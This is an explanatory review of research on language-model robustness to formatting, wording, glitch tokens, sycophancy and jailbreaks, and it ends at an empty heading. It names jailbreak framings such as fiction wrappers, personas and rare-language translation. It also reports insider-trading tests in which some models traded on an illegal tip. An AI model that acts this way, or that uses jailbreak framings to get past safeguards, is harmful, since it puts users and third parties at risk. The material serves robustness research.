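# Building language models robust to formatting changes, glitches and jailbreaks: the research agenda and its obstacles

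## What a superficial change to a prompt is, and what a robust model would do

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Ideally the answer would depend only on what the prompt asks, but in practice it also depends on the prompt's layout, stray characters and irrelevant remarks. Robustness researchers measure this unwanted dependence and look for ways to remove it.

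Suppose a user asks a model "What is 2 + 2?", with the options (A) 4 and (B) 5. Putting each option on its own line, or writing "A." instead of "(A)", does not change the question, but it can move the model from the right option to the wrong one. The user might also paste in a string that rarely appeared in the model's training data, such as an odd username from a web page. The model may then garble the string or produce text unrelated to the sum. Someone might also put a misleading sentence before the question. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses the sentence "A math expert usually answers (B)". A model that then picks 5 shows sycophancy, which means adopting a user's view even though it is wrong.

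Few current models would get such an easy sum wrong, but meaningless text can still change their answers to exam-level questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put pseudo-words before test questions and found that individual answers flipped in every model they tried, including GPT-5.5. Misleading text does more damage when the request is dangerous. Irpan and colleagues describe a model that ignores a direct request for help building a bomb but complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building bombs. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get this kind of compliance.

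### From text to answer

A separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the numbers at every position, using those at earlier positions as well. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

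This procedure does not distinguish tokens that carry content from tokens that only format it. An extra space changes the sequence of tokens, which changes the activations and, to some degree, the probabilities. When two candidate answers have similar probabilities, a small shift can change which one is more likely. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes the same property as a security problem: the input has no explicit boundary between instructions and data, so any input token can in principle influence every token of the output.

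A model that draws its tokens at random can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so a different answer after an edit does not prove that the edit caused the change. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a Meta-led study of how edits change test scores, ran each prompt once. It therefore treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound wherever the model draws tokens at random.

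A model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, when developers adjust its parameters until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters further on a smaller dataset chosen to shape the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset contains prompts x with desired answers y, and training raises the sum of log p(y | x) over the pairs, where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training raises the average reward that a scoring rule or a second model gives them. Refusal training is fine-tuning on harmful requests with refusals as the desired answers. Anwar and colleagues point out that its examples cover a much narrower range of text than pre-training did. A model may therefore understand a request in an obscure language or in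 code even though no refusal example resembled it.

### The goal, stated formally

Write f(x) for the model's answer to the prompt x. Let T be a set of permitted edits, where each edit t turns x into another prompt t(x). The model is invariant under T if

f(t(x)) is equivalent to f(x), for every prompt x and every t in T.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write the condition with a plain equals sign in *Position*, which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves. The formula doesn't specify which edits belong in T or when two answers count as equivalent, and what the condition requires depends on both.

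For test questions with an answer key, it is fairly easy to decide which edits belong in T. Romanou and colleagues include an edit if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information needed to answer the question. Typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, paraphrases and added emotional phrases all qualify. They had a language model judge samples of every kind of edit, and three human experts check the riskiest kinds, such as deleted or merged words. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

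The line between superficial and substantial edits is less clear for changes to tone or framing, which *In other words*, an investigation of models from mid-2026, places at the far end of a scale that begins with formatting. It is less clear still for facts about the person asking. Pres and colleagues want answers that do not vary with a user's background where it is irrelevant, but they also describe systems that deliberately adapt to preferences a user has supplied. Adding "I am a nurse" to a prompt should not change the answer to a sum, but it may properly change the answer to a question about drug doses. The same edit can therefore be superficial for one prompt and substantial for another, so strictly speaking T has to depend on x.

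It can be hard to decide whether two answers are equivalent. For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can compare the letters chosen, unless the edit reorders the options. In that case, the model should choose the same option under its new letter. Mathematicians call this property equivariance and write it as f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where f is the model, g is the change to the input and g′ is the matching change to the output. For free text, a character-by-character comparison is far too strict. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) defines consistency broadly, as using language similarly in similar settings or avoiding contradictions, but two answers can meet one of these standards and fail the other. For example, a reply that states a safe dose doesn't contradict one that recommends asking a pharmacist, but a patient would hardly call them the same answer. For harmful requests, researchers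 usually check only whether the model refuses both times.

Invariance also does not guarantee correctness. A model that answers (A) to every question satisfies the formula, as does one that refuses everything. A robust model therefore has to answer the plain prompt well, keep that answer under every permitted edit, and still respond differently to prompts that differ in substance. For example, it should answer a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one. Refusing such a question is called over-refusal.

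Zhang, Wu and colleagues' survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) combines correctness and consistency in one expression. It adds the model's error on the original prompt, its error on the edited prompt and the distance between the two outputs, with weights on the last two terms. It defines the most robust model as the one with the smallest total under the edit that makes that model's total largest.

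### Ordinary variation, faults and attacks

Taking the maximum over T means judging a model by its worst moment. Whether that is reasonable depends on where the edits come from.

People don't choose separators or make typing errors to defeat a model, so the useful quantity is the average rate at which the answer changes when t is drawn from the distribution of edits that people really make. A single fixed template gives only one draw from that distribution, which can be misleading. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that an evaluator can put any of the tested models in the lead just by changing the character that separates the examples in a prompt.

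The average has to be taken over changes in individual answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total score. If an edit makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, accuracy stays the same although two answers changed. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found this pattern behind GPT-5.5's apparently steady scores, which shifted by no more than 0.9 percentage points. Ordinary variation can also be harmful. *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* describes an insider-trading scenario in which paraphrasing and reformatting alone took three models from no violations to violations in 70–88% of runs. The models with severe inconsistency came from the Llama 3.3, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen families.

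Glitches are closer to defects in a product. A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that rarely appeared in training, so training never properly set the numbers that represent it. Bugs in the software that runs a model can produce equally strange output from a normal prompt. Averaging results over everyday prompts reveals little about glitches, because the trigger may almost never appear in those prompts. The practical task is to find the faulty entry or the bug and fix it. Gibberish does not necessarily contain glitch tokens. The pseudo-words in the experiment by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang were random strings of three to eight letters, which a tokenizer breaks into mostly familiar fragments. The flips they caused show the effect of irrelevant context and tell us little about glitch tokens.

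Jailbreaks come from an adversary, so a model's average performance is a nearly useless measure of its robustness to them. Suppose a model refuses 99 of every 100 disguised versions of a harmful request. An attacker who tries 100 versions, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once, which is enough. The maximum in the survey's definition fits this case, but nobody can compute it because nobody can write down T. Anwar and colleagues observe that neither the attacker's possible actions nor the attacker's goals have a clear formal description, which makes robustness harder to study for language models than for image classifiers. Their examples of jailbreaks include unintelligible strings, pictures made of typed characters, invented personas and translations into rarely used languages. An attack success rate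 measured on a fixed list of such prompts may understate what a patient attacker with other ideas could achieve.

Sycophancy falls between ordinary variation and attack. A user who writes "I think it's B" is usually sincere and isn't searching for a weak point. But unlike a stray space, the remark pulls the model's answer in a particular direction.

### How the agenda took shape

Researchers wanted models that ignore irrelevant changes long before chatbots existed. Designers of image-recognition networks built some of this robustness into the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so shifting an object produces a correspondingly shifted response. Others relied on data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training examples with their labels unchanged. Consistency regularization doesn't need labels, because it only requires knowing that two inputs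 should get the same answer. Irpan and colleagues trace their method to work by Xie and colleagues in 2020, who trained models to make consistent predictions for an unlabelled example and an altered copy of it, and to Siamese networks, which learn to produce similar activations for an image and its rotated versions.

In 2024, *Foundational Challenges*, a research agenda by Anwar and colleagues, still treated prompt sensitivity and jailbreaks as separate problems. It sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Prompt sensitivity appears as a problem for evaluation, because evaluators cannot tell what a model is capable of if the result depends on the wording. One question is how evaluations can account for this sensitivity, which may be impossible to eliminate completely, according to the agenda. Jailbreaks appear under security, with questions about attack methods, standard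 tests of success, and whether robustness to one type of attack carries over to others.

In their 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Irpan and colleagues treat sycophancy and jailbreaks together. They argue that in both cases the model already behaves well on the clean prompt, which is the request without the added text. Its behaviour there can serve as the training target for the wrapped prompt, which surrounds the same request with misleading or adversarial text. They train the model to match either its outputs on the clean prompt (a method called BCT) or its activations (ACT). The motive is partly practical, because stored answers become outdated when a developer revises its guidelines or when an older, weaker model wrote them. Fresh answers from the current model avoid both problems. In a shorter account of the work, Irpan and colleagues suggest that alignment may sometimes depend less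 on saying exactly the right thing than on saying the same thing across situations. This holds only where the model's answer to the clean prompt was already good.

### The argument against judging answers one at a time

Pres and colleagues turned this into a general thesis at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The usual objectives for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are sums of terms that each contain one prompt and its answer, so no term compares the answers to two related prompts. Some failures, however, can't be seen in any single answer. Suppose a user submits an essay and says he is proud of it, and the model praises it. Another user submits the same essay, says she dislikes it, and gets a cool review. Either review could pass as a reasonable opinion, but comparing them shows that the model was responding to the user's feelings about the essay.

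Why not simply train on more data? Consistency could emerge from training on single examples, the authors grant, if the data covered enough cases. But developers are close to exhausting the text they can easily obtain, and the failures persist. Their alternative is to score answers jointly. One first specifies a relation R between prompts and a relation S that should then hold between the answers. The consistency function φ equals −1 when R holds and S fails, and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, R picks out prompts that ask the same thing but reveal different preferences, and S requires answers with the same meaning. Training can then maximize

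L(θ) + λ · E[φ],

where L(θ) is an ordinary objective for a model with parameters θ, E[φ] is the average consistency score over related prompts, and λ sets how much consistency counts. Other choices of R and S cover paraphrases, or pairs of statements that contradict each other.

The thesis is most convincing where no answer key exists, as with the essay. A grader who knows arithmetic can tell that 5 is the wrong answer to 2 + 2 without looking at a second prompt. Comparing the two prompts still shows that the remark about the math expert caused the error, not the difficulty of the sum.

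One objection is that the scheme only moves the difficulty, since somebody still has to specify R and S, which amounts to choosing T and the standard of equivalence. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right one, and that language models can do the checking on a large scale. This seems a better defence of S than of R, because recognizing that two answers agree is often easy. Specifying R requires deciding whether a user's remark is relevant to the question. A sycophantic model gets that judgement wrong, and a model acting as judge may get it wrong too.

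The paper acknowledges that a model could avoid contradiction trivially, by becoming vague or overcautious, so it keeps L(θ) in the objective. It also acknowledges that hand-built structure has often brought small gains in machine learning compared with scale, and responds that it constrains behaviour but leaves the architecture free. It does not ask for perfect consistency, and it treats when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes it harmfully rigid as an open empirical question. The case studies cannot settle that question because they define consistency functions and cite earlier results, without reporting new experiments.

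## Measuring how much answers change

To measure how far a model is from invariance, a researcher has to choose edits, run the model on the edited prompts and reduce the results to a number. The same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on how many edits the researcher tries and how the scoring software parses the answers.

### The gap between the best and the worst format

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) provides an early measure. It studies few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples before the question it has to answer. The choice of layout for these examples usually seems too trivial to report.

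Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar, meaning a set of rules, that generates plausible layouts. Each field in a layout has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. The rules can change the separator, put the descriptor in capitals, join fields with line breaks or vertical bars, and label answer options as (A), as [A] or with Roman numerals. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. The measure, called the spread, is the gap between the best and the worst equivalent format:

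spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D),

where p₁ to pₙ are the sampled formats, D is the set of test questions and m is the model's accuracy.

Running every format on every question would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread treats the formats as slot machines with unknown payout rates. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's possible accuracy, draws one value from every distribution, and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. The results narrow that format's distribution, so the promising formats get most of the questions. Half the budget goes to finding the best format this way, and the other half to finding the worst by testing the format with the lowest draw instead.

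Sclar and colleagues applied this to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten formats each. The largest spread was 76 accuracy points, on LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 Meta model with 13 billion parameters. The median over all models and settings was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the largest spread was 56 points and the median was 6.4. The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

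A smaller edit had similar effects on newer models. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (September 2025), researchers at Meta and New York University changed only the character separating the solved examples in the prompt. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The spread in scores was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. On a test of everyday knowledge, the spread was larger for Llama 3.1 70B (40 points) than for the 8B version (29.1).

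GPT-4o scored 78.6% on MMLU with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?", a spread of 45.6 points. Its average over all the separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The lowest score is about four standard deviations below the average, so the spread mostly reflects the result for "?". A spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, and testing more formats can widen it but not narrow it, which is why Sclar and colleagues call their ten-format figures lower bounds. Spreads from two studies are also hard to compare if the studies tested different numbers of formats.

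### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues published in March 2026 and revised in October, starts from individual answers. It takes existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key, and applies 15 kinds of edit to them:

- Six edits work on words: typos, deleted function words such as "of", spaces around punctuation, long runs of spaces, merged words and split words.
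- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- The last group consists of three kinds of paraphrase, which GPT-4o wrote.

Some of these edits are heavy. By default, every word has a 50% chance of getting typos, and few people make that many. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added more typos, so ordinary typing probably lowers accuracy less than their main results suggest.

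The edits seldom changed a question's meaning. The check described earlier found five failures in 2,400 edited questions. These came from splitting phrases such as "greater than" or deleting small words that expressed a relation between quantities. Human experts and the judging model agreed in 94% of the cases both assessed.

For each question i and each edit j, Romanou and colleagues record Yᵢⱼ = 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They then divide the variance of these scores into two parts:

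Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

V_item is the variance between questions, after averaging each question's score over all its phrasings. It is large when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. V_prompt is the variance between phrasings of the same question, averaged over the questions. It is zero if no edit changes whether an answer is correct. The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by the total variance, Var(Y). A model's overall score is the sum of V_prompt over all benchmarks divided by the sum of their total variances.

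Suppose a model answers four questions in four phrasings each, with these results:

| Question | Correct under phrasings 1–4 | Share correct, p | Variance within the question, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1100 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1110 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

V_prompt is the average of the last column, 0.109. The model got 9 of 16 answers right, so Var(Y) = 9/16 × 7/16 = 0.246. The brittleness score is 0.109 / 0.246, or 0.44. The remaining 0.137 is V_item, which reflects how easy question 1 was for this model and that question 2 was too hard for it.

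The score is a ratio, so it can mislead when nearly all the questions are easy. A model that gets 98 of 100 questions right under every phrasing, and the other two right under half of them, has a V_prompt of only 0.005. But its total variance is only 0.0099, so its brittleness is about 0.51. A second model gets 50 questions right and 46 wrong under every phrasing, and the other four right under half of them. Its answers change on twice as many questions, yet its brittleness is only 0.04. Researchers therefore need to report V_prompt alongside the ratio.

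### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows each model's accuracy on the unedited questions, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, and how many points it lost under the worst edit in each group. These results are for prompts without solved examples.

| Model | Unedited accuracy (%) | Word edits | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
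|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words hurt every model by a similar amount. Padding mainly hurt the open-weight models. The drop of about 21% reported in the abstract matches the effect of quotation marks on Llama 3.1 8B. Paraphrases made little difference except to GPT-5. Claude looks steadier than GPT-5, but the results vary a lot between benchmarks. The 95% intervals for word edits are 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5. GPT-5 might also have done better with more time to reason.

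The brittleness score was around one half for most of the open-weight models and above roughly a quarter for the two commercial ones. Prompt variation also accounted for more than half of the variance on two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models have about the same level of knowledge, so differences in robustness account for most of the variation. On GPQA, guessing could also contribute, since a model that doesn't know the answer may choose a different letter when the prompt changes.

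A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between two models with nearly equal scores. Some edits changed the ranking more than others. The rank correlation between the original and edited results, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for added line breaks.

Edits can also compound. On MMLU, some pairs of edits lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by about 45%, and the order of the edits mattered. The sharpest drops were on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, where word edits lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied broken words such as "numbe r" into their code, which then failed to run. It is debatable whether such an edit is superficial, because the damaged text includes names that the program has to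 use. The meaning check covered only the multiple-choice benchmarks, not HumanEval.

Romanou and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps, made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly more robust to typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Across 83,870 questions, it corrected 3,413 answers and made 1,454 correct ones wrong. The edits lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without chain-of-thought and by 2.38 points with it. GPT-5, acting as judge, also rated the written reasoning slightly lower on the edited questions. A model that misreads the prompt may carry the mistake through its reasoning.

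### Newer models and longer prompts

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's experiment with pseudo-words, described earlier, shows that GPT-5.5 still flips individual answers. The other recent evidence, on layout in very long prompts, comes from Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Eliav tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models. He generated a fictional reference work, so that no model could know the answers from training, and presented the same facts as plain text, prose, a table or Markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists).

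Layout hardly mattered in short prompts, because the models recalled nearly everything. Differences appeared at about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. One model's accuracy varied by 48 points between layouts at 128,000 tokens, and the best layout for one model and length was the worst for another. The formatted versions used 22–37% more tokens than plain text, and accuracy fell as each model approached the longest prompt it could handle, so some of the gap may reflect prompt length.

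In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models between 10 and 160 rules to follow at once. By 80 rules, no model in any layout obeyed all of them in a single response. An evaluator who compared layouts only at that difficulty would find no difference between them, because every score would be zero. The same would happen with a test so easy that every score was 100%. Scores can reveal sensitivity to format only when the model succeeds some of the time but not always.

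### What can imitate an effect of the prompt

A changed answer is evidence of prompt sensitivity only if the answer would have stayed the same without the edit. The simplest reason it might have changed anyway is random sampling. If a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.9 whatever the phrasing, two runs on the same prompt will differ in correctness 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. An experiment with one run per phrasing would record a within-question variance of about 0.09, all of it due to sampling.

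The remedy is to repeat every prompt, including the unedited one. Romanou and colleagues give the formula for this case, with a third term for variation between runs:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt + V_run.

They ran each prompt only once, so their figure for V_prompt includes V_run. They reduced this problem for Claude by setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses tokens, and at 0 it always chooses the most probable token.

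Even at temperature 0, a model on a public server can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, on an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A common explanation for the differing answers was that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, writes that he used to believe this.

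Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, shows that this explanation is incomplete. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives results that match to the last bit. Answers vary mainly because a server processes requests from several users together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the software arranges its additions differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

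The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text can then diverge. In the lab's demonstration, summarized in lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. After the lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that calculate in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Researchers who run a model themselves can use these routines, although they are slower. Researchers who use a company's servers can only repeat the prompt and count how often the answer changes. A one-letter answer probably changes less often than a long text, which has many more points where it can diverge.

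Scoring can create a third kind of false effect, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that it accounts for much of the reported sensitivity. Many evaluations score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, or by searching its output for a fixed pattern. If a template leads the model to write "the second option" where the software expects "B", the software marks a correct answer wrong.

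Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and scored the responses both in the usual way and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the usual software already recognizes equivalent expressions, results were nearly as stable with one method as with the other.

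### How much sensitivity survives better scoring

This objection weakens the older results, including those of Sclar and colleagues, who mostly compared the probabilities of the valid options. They found even larger spreads when they required the output to begin with the exact answer, as one would expect if the scoring method contributes to the effect.

This also applies to parts of Brittlebench, whose software accepts only a letter inside a required marker. When the prompt contained solved examples, padding with quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing among four options would get 25%, so many of the outputs probably contained no answer the software could read. Users might still care about a failure to follow the answer format, especially if another program has to process the output, but it tells us little about what the model knows.

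However, rigid scoring cannot explain all of the lost accuracy. In the comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought, Romanou and colleagues excluded every question for which the software failed to find an answer. The edits still lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without chain-of-thought. The starting accuracy in that comparison was 92.0%, compared with 78.6% in the main results, so the losses in the two analyses are not directly comparable.

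The two papers also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues found that total scores stayed stable when GPT-4o reworded the templates. Romanou and colleagues found the same for GPT-4o's paraphrases, except with GPT-5. The large drops they reported came from typos, stray spaces and padding, which Hua and colleagues did not test. An evaluation that changes only the wording, and keeps it fluent, will tend to find that a model is robust, perhaps because a language model's paraphrases are tidier than the questions people write.

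In the data from Hua and colleagues, too, individual answers can change while total scores stay stable. They had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions (86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA), the answers were all correct or all wrong. Correctness changed on the other 27%, though Hua and colleagues read the result as evidence that templates have minimal impact. Since people marked the answers and the models always chose the most probable token, neither rigid scoring nor random sampling can explain most of those changes. The sample came from Gemma 2 and GPT-4.1-mini, so the rate may differ in stronger models.

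### Rewording tests of honesty and safety

Tests of a model's conduct usually contain far fewer scenarios than knowledge tests, so the wording of each scenario affects the result more. The insider-trading test mentioned earlier has one scenario, in which the model works as a trading agent for a company in trouble, receives an illegal tip and decides whether to use it. The experimenters wrote 36 variants that differed in names, wording, punctuation or formatting. They gave each variant 300 times to seven models, six of them from 2025.

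The GPT and Claude models never traded on the tip. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 43% of runs when its employer was called Meridian Partners, and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. Random sampling is unlikely to explain the difference. With 300 runs, the standard error is at most about three percentage points, and when the experimenters repeated the original story in six sets of 300 runs, the results varied much less than they did between the variants. These results come from one story, and the GPT and Claude models might behave differently in another.

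A small experiment in mid-2026 used a wider range of tests and got a much less clear result. It measured honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy in 14 models. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, from typos to changes in tone and framing. The experiment used only seven base prompts, and ran each original 20 times and each variation four times. The experimenters expected deeper changes to have larger effects and stronger models to be more robust, but found neither pattern overall.

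In the sycophancy test, almost all models' scores differed more between variations than between repeats of the same prompt. The evidence for this was weaker in the other two tests. Only hypothetical framing had a consistent effect, making models more sycophantic. It affected weaker models more, although this trend came largely from older Llama models. With four runs per variation, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects, so it doesn't rule out that stronger models are more robust.

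These tests also need a judge to decide whether a response was honest or harmful, usually another language model with its own prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) measures the effect of rewording the judge's instructions while keeping the responses the same. One group of instructions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while others used phrases such as "senior AI safety evaluator". Although the instructions were meant to be equivalent, judges given the first group labelled a higher share of responses as harmful in all four conditions.

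This limits how far a judge model can solve the scoring problem. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer, so it only had to recognize a match, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results. A safety judge has no answer key, so the study of judge instructions could show that the verdicts differed but not which were right. An evaluator who rewords both a scenario and the judge's instructions can't tell which change affected the score. To separate the effects, they can keep the responses fixed and vary only the judge, then keep the judge fixed and vary only the scenario.

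### Averages, worst cases and individual answers

In the four-question example, the result depends heavily on the measure used. The four phrasings score 75%, 75%, 50% and 25%, so the average is 56%, the worst score is 25% and the spread is 50 points. Correctness stays the same across all four phrasings on half of the questions.

Suppose question 3 still has the results 1100, but question 4 has 0011. Every phrasing then scores 50%, so the spread is zero and the worst phrasing is no worse than the average. Yet the results for two of the four questions change with the phrasing, and brittleness rises to 0.50.

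Average accuracy over realistic edits is the best guide to how often users will get a correct answer, and it doesn't systematically rise or fall as the evaluator adds more edits of the same kind. It doesn't measure whether the same user would get a different answer after rephrasing. To measure that, evaluators need the share of questions whose answers change when the prompt is edited, and the share whose answers change when the same prompt is run again.

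Worst-case measures suit situations where a single failure is serious. One form reports the score of the worst single template, which is 50% in the modified example. The other takes the worst phrasing separately for each question, which gives only 25%, because question 1 is the only one the model answers correctly every time. This second form is closer to a real attack, since an attacker can tailor the wording to each request, and attack success rates follow the same logic. Scores on both forms tend to fall as the evaluator tries more edits, so a worst-case result means little without the number of attempts.

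Brittleness uses every answer, so it depends less on one unlucky phrasing. But Romanou and colleagues note that a more aggressive set of edits would automatically raise it, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same edits. Brittleness also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. If the right answer is A and the model switches from B to C, both answers score 0 and V_prompt does not change. An evaluator can catch such changes by recording which option the model chose as well as whether it was correct.

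## Why formatting and wording change the answer

Formatting reaches a model only as tokens. A vocabulary often has separate entries for the same word with a space in front of it, without one, and with a capital letter. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D", with a leading space, is token 423. That difference carries through to the activations and the probabilities. (Entries that hardly appeared in training cause stranger failures, which the next section covers.)

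*Mind the Gap* (2025) tests how much the handling of a single space can change a model's score. Evaluators often end a multiple-choice prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the option letters as the next token. They can put a space at the end of the prompt and compare "A" through "D", or leave the space out and compare " A" through " D". The finished text looks the same either way. On MMLU, all 15 open-weight models scored higher when the space and the letter formed one token, although none gained more than 2.5 points. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. The choice also changed the top-ranked model on MMLU, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the separate space to Qwen 2.5 72B with the joined one.

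Number labels serve as a control because Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits " 1" into a space and "1", which leaves the same final token under both conventions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% both ways. The intervention changed only the tokens, so it shows that tokenization can change answers. The experimenters did not trace the change through the model's activations. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing before answering, the gain shrank to half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

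### Narrow margins

A small shift in the probabilities changes the model's top answer only if the top two were already close. The following table uses invented numbers to show an edit that makes option B 10% more likely relative to each of the others.

| | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, original | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.08 | A |
| Question 1, edited | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.08 | B |
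| Question 2, original | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | A |
| Question 2, edited | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | A |

The edit has the same relative effect on both questions, but it changes only the answer on which the model was undecided.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested whether reordering the options changes a model's answer more often when its two leading options are close. They studied 41 versions of open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. They rotated the options of every question so that each option appeared once under each letter, and counted a flip whenever the model switched to a different option. When they compared a random question that flipped with a random one that did not, the question that flipped had the smaller gap between its two leading options about 85% of the time (the median over all combinations of model and benchmark). The pattern held even among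 questions that a model got wrong in every order. This evidence is correlational, because they did not change the gap to see whether flips followed.

More accurate models also flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This is partly arithmetic, because a question whose answer flips must be answered wrong at least once. A model that is right 95% of the time over four orders can therefore flip on at most 20% of the questions. Ok and colleagues found the relationship even where this limit had no effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the US law school admission test, where shuffling the options changed the results on 0.5–6.2% of questions for frontier models and on 25–30% for small ones.

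A narrow margin makes a flip possible. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the margin is narrow and what pushes the answer one way or the other.

### Familiar and unfamiliar text

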